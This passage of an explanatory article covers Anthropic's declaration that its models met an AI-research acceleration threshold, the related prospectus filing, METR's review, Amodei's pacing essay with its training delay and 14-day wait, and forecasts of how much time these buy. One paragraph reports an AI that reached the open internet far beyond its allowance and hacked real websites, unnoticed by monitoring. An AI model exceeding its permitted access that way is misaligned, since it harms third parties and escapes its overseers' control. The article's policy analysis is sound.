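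Anthropic used a forecast because much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, such as test scores, but outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but couldn't publish them. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

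A forecast also gives the company more discretion. In November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, although it could have cited its current models as evidence that it had not. Another company, or Anthropic in a different year, could instead keep forecasting that the doubling was a little further off.

Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that sell shares can be sued for omitting an important risk, which may be why the news appeared first in a prospectus. Few people compare successive drafts of a prospectus, so a warning there is easy to miss.

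The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had mixed incentives. Mowshowitz took the October version to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having its models help build better ones, and that the company expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't. The threshold is meant to provide warning of this same process, but investors could reasonably have taken the November 10 amendment as good news.

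### What Anthropic did next

The policy's measures for the threshold do not include an automatic halt, and some were already in place. The security projects had begun by April, and METR had reviewed the relevant section of both the February and August risk reports. As for other changes, the company wrote in the November 10 filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

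The "eyes on everything" monitoring system may be the hardest measure to carry out. Anthropic's monitoring had missed a lot that summer. According to Mowshowitz, its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one test and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. It already monitored some of its logs automatically, so part of the problem was that nobody had looked at the right ones in time.

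The larger measures came on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic had taken toward following them voluntarily. There were three main ones:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.
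- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the essay included other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

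Amodei didn't mention the threshold when he explained the delay. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time, and needed the weeks of delay to improve both. No incident had prompted the decision. He presented the steps as a way to show that he believed in the principles he was proposing for everyone.

The policy didn't require the delay either. One of its two promises to delay depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, and Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other depends on every comparable competitor having strong protections. But Anthropic had stated in its April revision that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, and in November it did so.

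The 14-day wait is more closely related to self-improvement. Amodei complained that people often treat recursive self-improvement as binary when it is "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, AI companies have for years used models to filter data and speed up the mathematics on their chips. Self-improvement with no humans involved is at the other end, and Amodei thought it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He proposed a waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between the two. The law he has in mind would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

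A waiting period has the advantage over a speedup threshold that nobody has to measure the speedup. A 14-day-old model is 28 days of normal progress behind the newest one when research runs at twice its normal pace, and 140 days behind when it runs at ten times that pace. The same rule holds a company back more as its research gets faster. But somebody still has to decide which models are new enough to count, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

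### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used its forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the medians of very wide distributions:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
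| 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this. The figure is so low because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay with the models they already have. They lose only the extra help that the new model would have given them. If that model would have made research 6% faster, for example, going without it for 42 days would set research back about two and a half days.

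Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he and Lifland were measuring different things. A six-week delay can lose a company a lot of business when its competitors are only a few months behind, but barely slow the arrival of dangerous AI. It also gives the company's security and alignment teams six more weeks to work on the next model before training begins. Amodei's stated purpose was to give them that time, which an estimate of the delay to capabilities doesn't include.

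Lifland was more positive about the 14-day wait, partly because it gives the company practice with a technique it may later need to apply more strictly. In his estimate for the longer wait, he generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model. Even on that assumption, he thought 60 to 90 days was much too short.

### Whether the alarm worked

Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, which some people had doubted any company would do. In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. The July revision fits that prediction fairly well, because it made the threshold harder to meet when Anthropic may have been close to it. The November decision doesn't fit, because Anthropic decided that it had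 met the threshold when it could have defended the opposite decision.

The number also let outsiders follow the trend. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's estimate of 1.9x, because Anthropic had already published estimates of at least 1.5x, in the September system card for Opus 5.5, and about 1.7x, in the card for a Haiku model. People watching for a single threshold crossing would have had no such series. But even specialists could miss the trend, since METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

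If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's announcement on November 10 was almost four months late, and the company had made nearly eight months of normal progress in the meantime. If Anthropic was right that even its November models had not produced the doubling, the announcement was early. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell which is true. Brinsa argues that this is the real problem, because the period between a company making an advance and disclosing it is when anyone could oversee it.

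The August report is harder to defend than the November date. Anthropic could have told the public that the figure was close to 2 without knowing whether it was 1.97 or 2.03. An additional lower threshold, at 1.5 for instance, would have been crossed by then and would have put the approach to 2 on record. It might also have led the Trust to ask for an outside review.

The strongest complaint about the threshold is that it changed little. Some of the policy's measures were already under way, the costly steps taken in November weren't in the policy, and Amodei gave other reasons for them. He had already called for a slowdown in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so he didn't need the threshold to conclude that research was going too fast.

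Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but wouldn't slow down alone. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that the company was delaying a training run alone. METR's findings and Anthropic's own decision about the threshold both came between those dates, and the people deciding on the delay probably considered them. But only the timing suggests a connection, and the delay could just as well have resulted from the security problems and Amodei's existing views.

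Some critics think the measures would be too weak no matter what prompted them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company can push others to adopt its safety practices. He thinks Anthropic's practices are still badly inadequate, and that by staying in the lead it encourages the others to race toward superintelligence. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many more years than the American lead would allow. Failing that, he would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

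Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of powerful AI are great, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.
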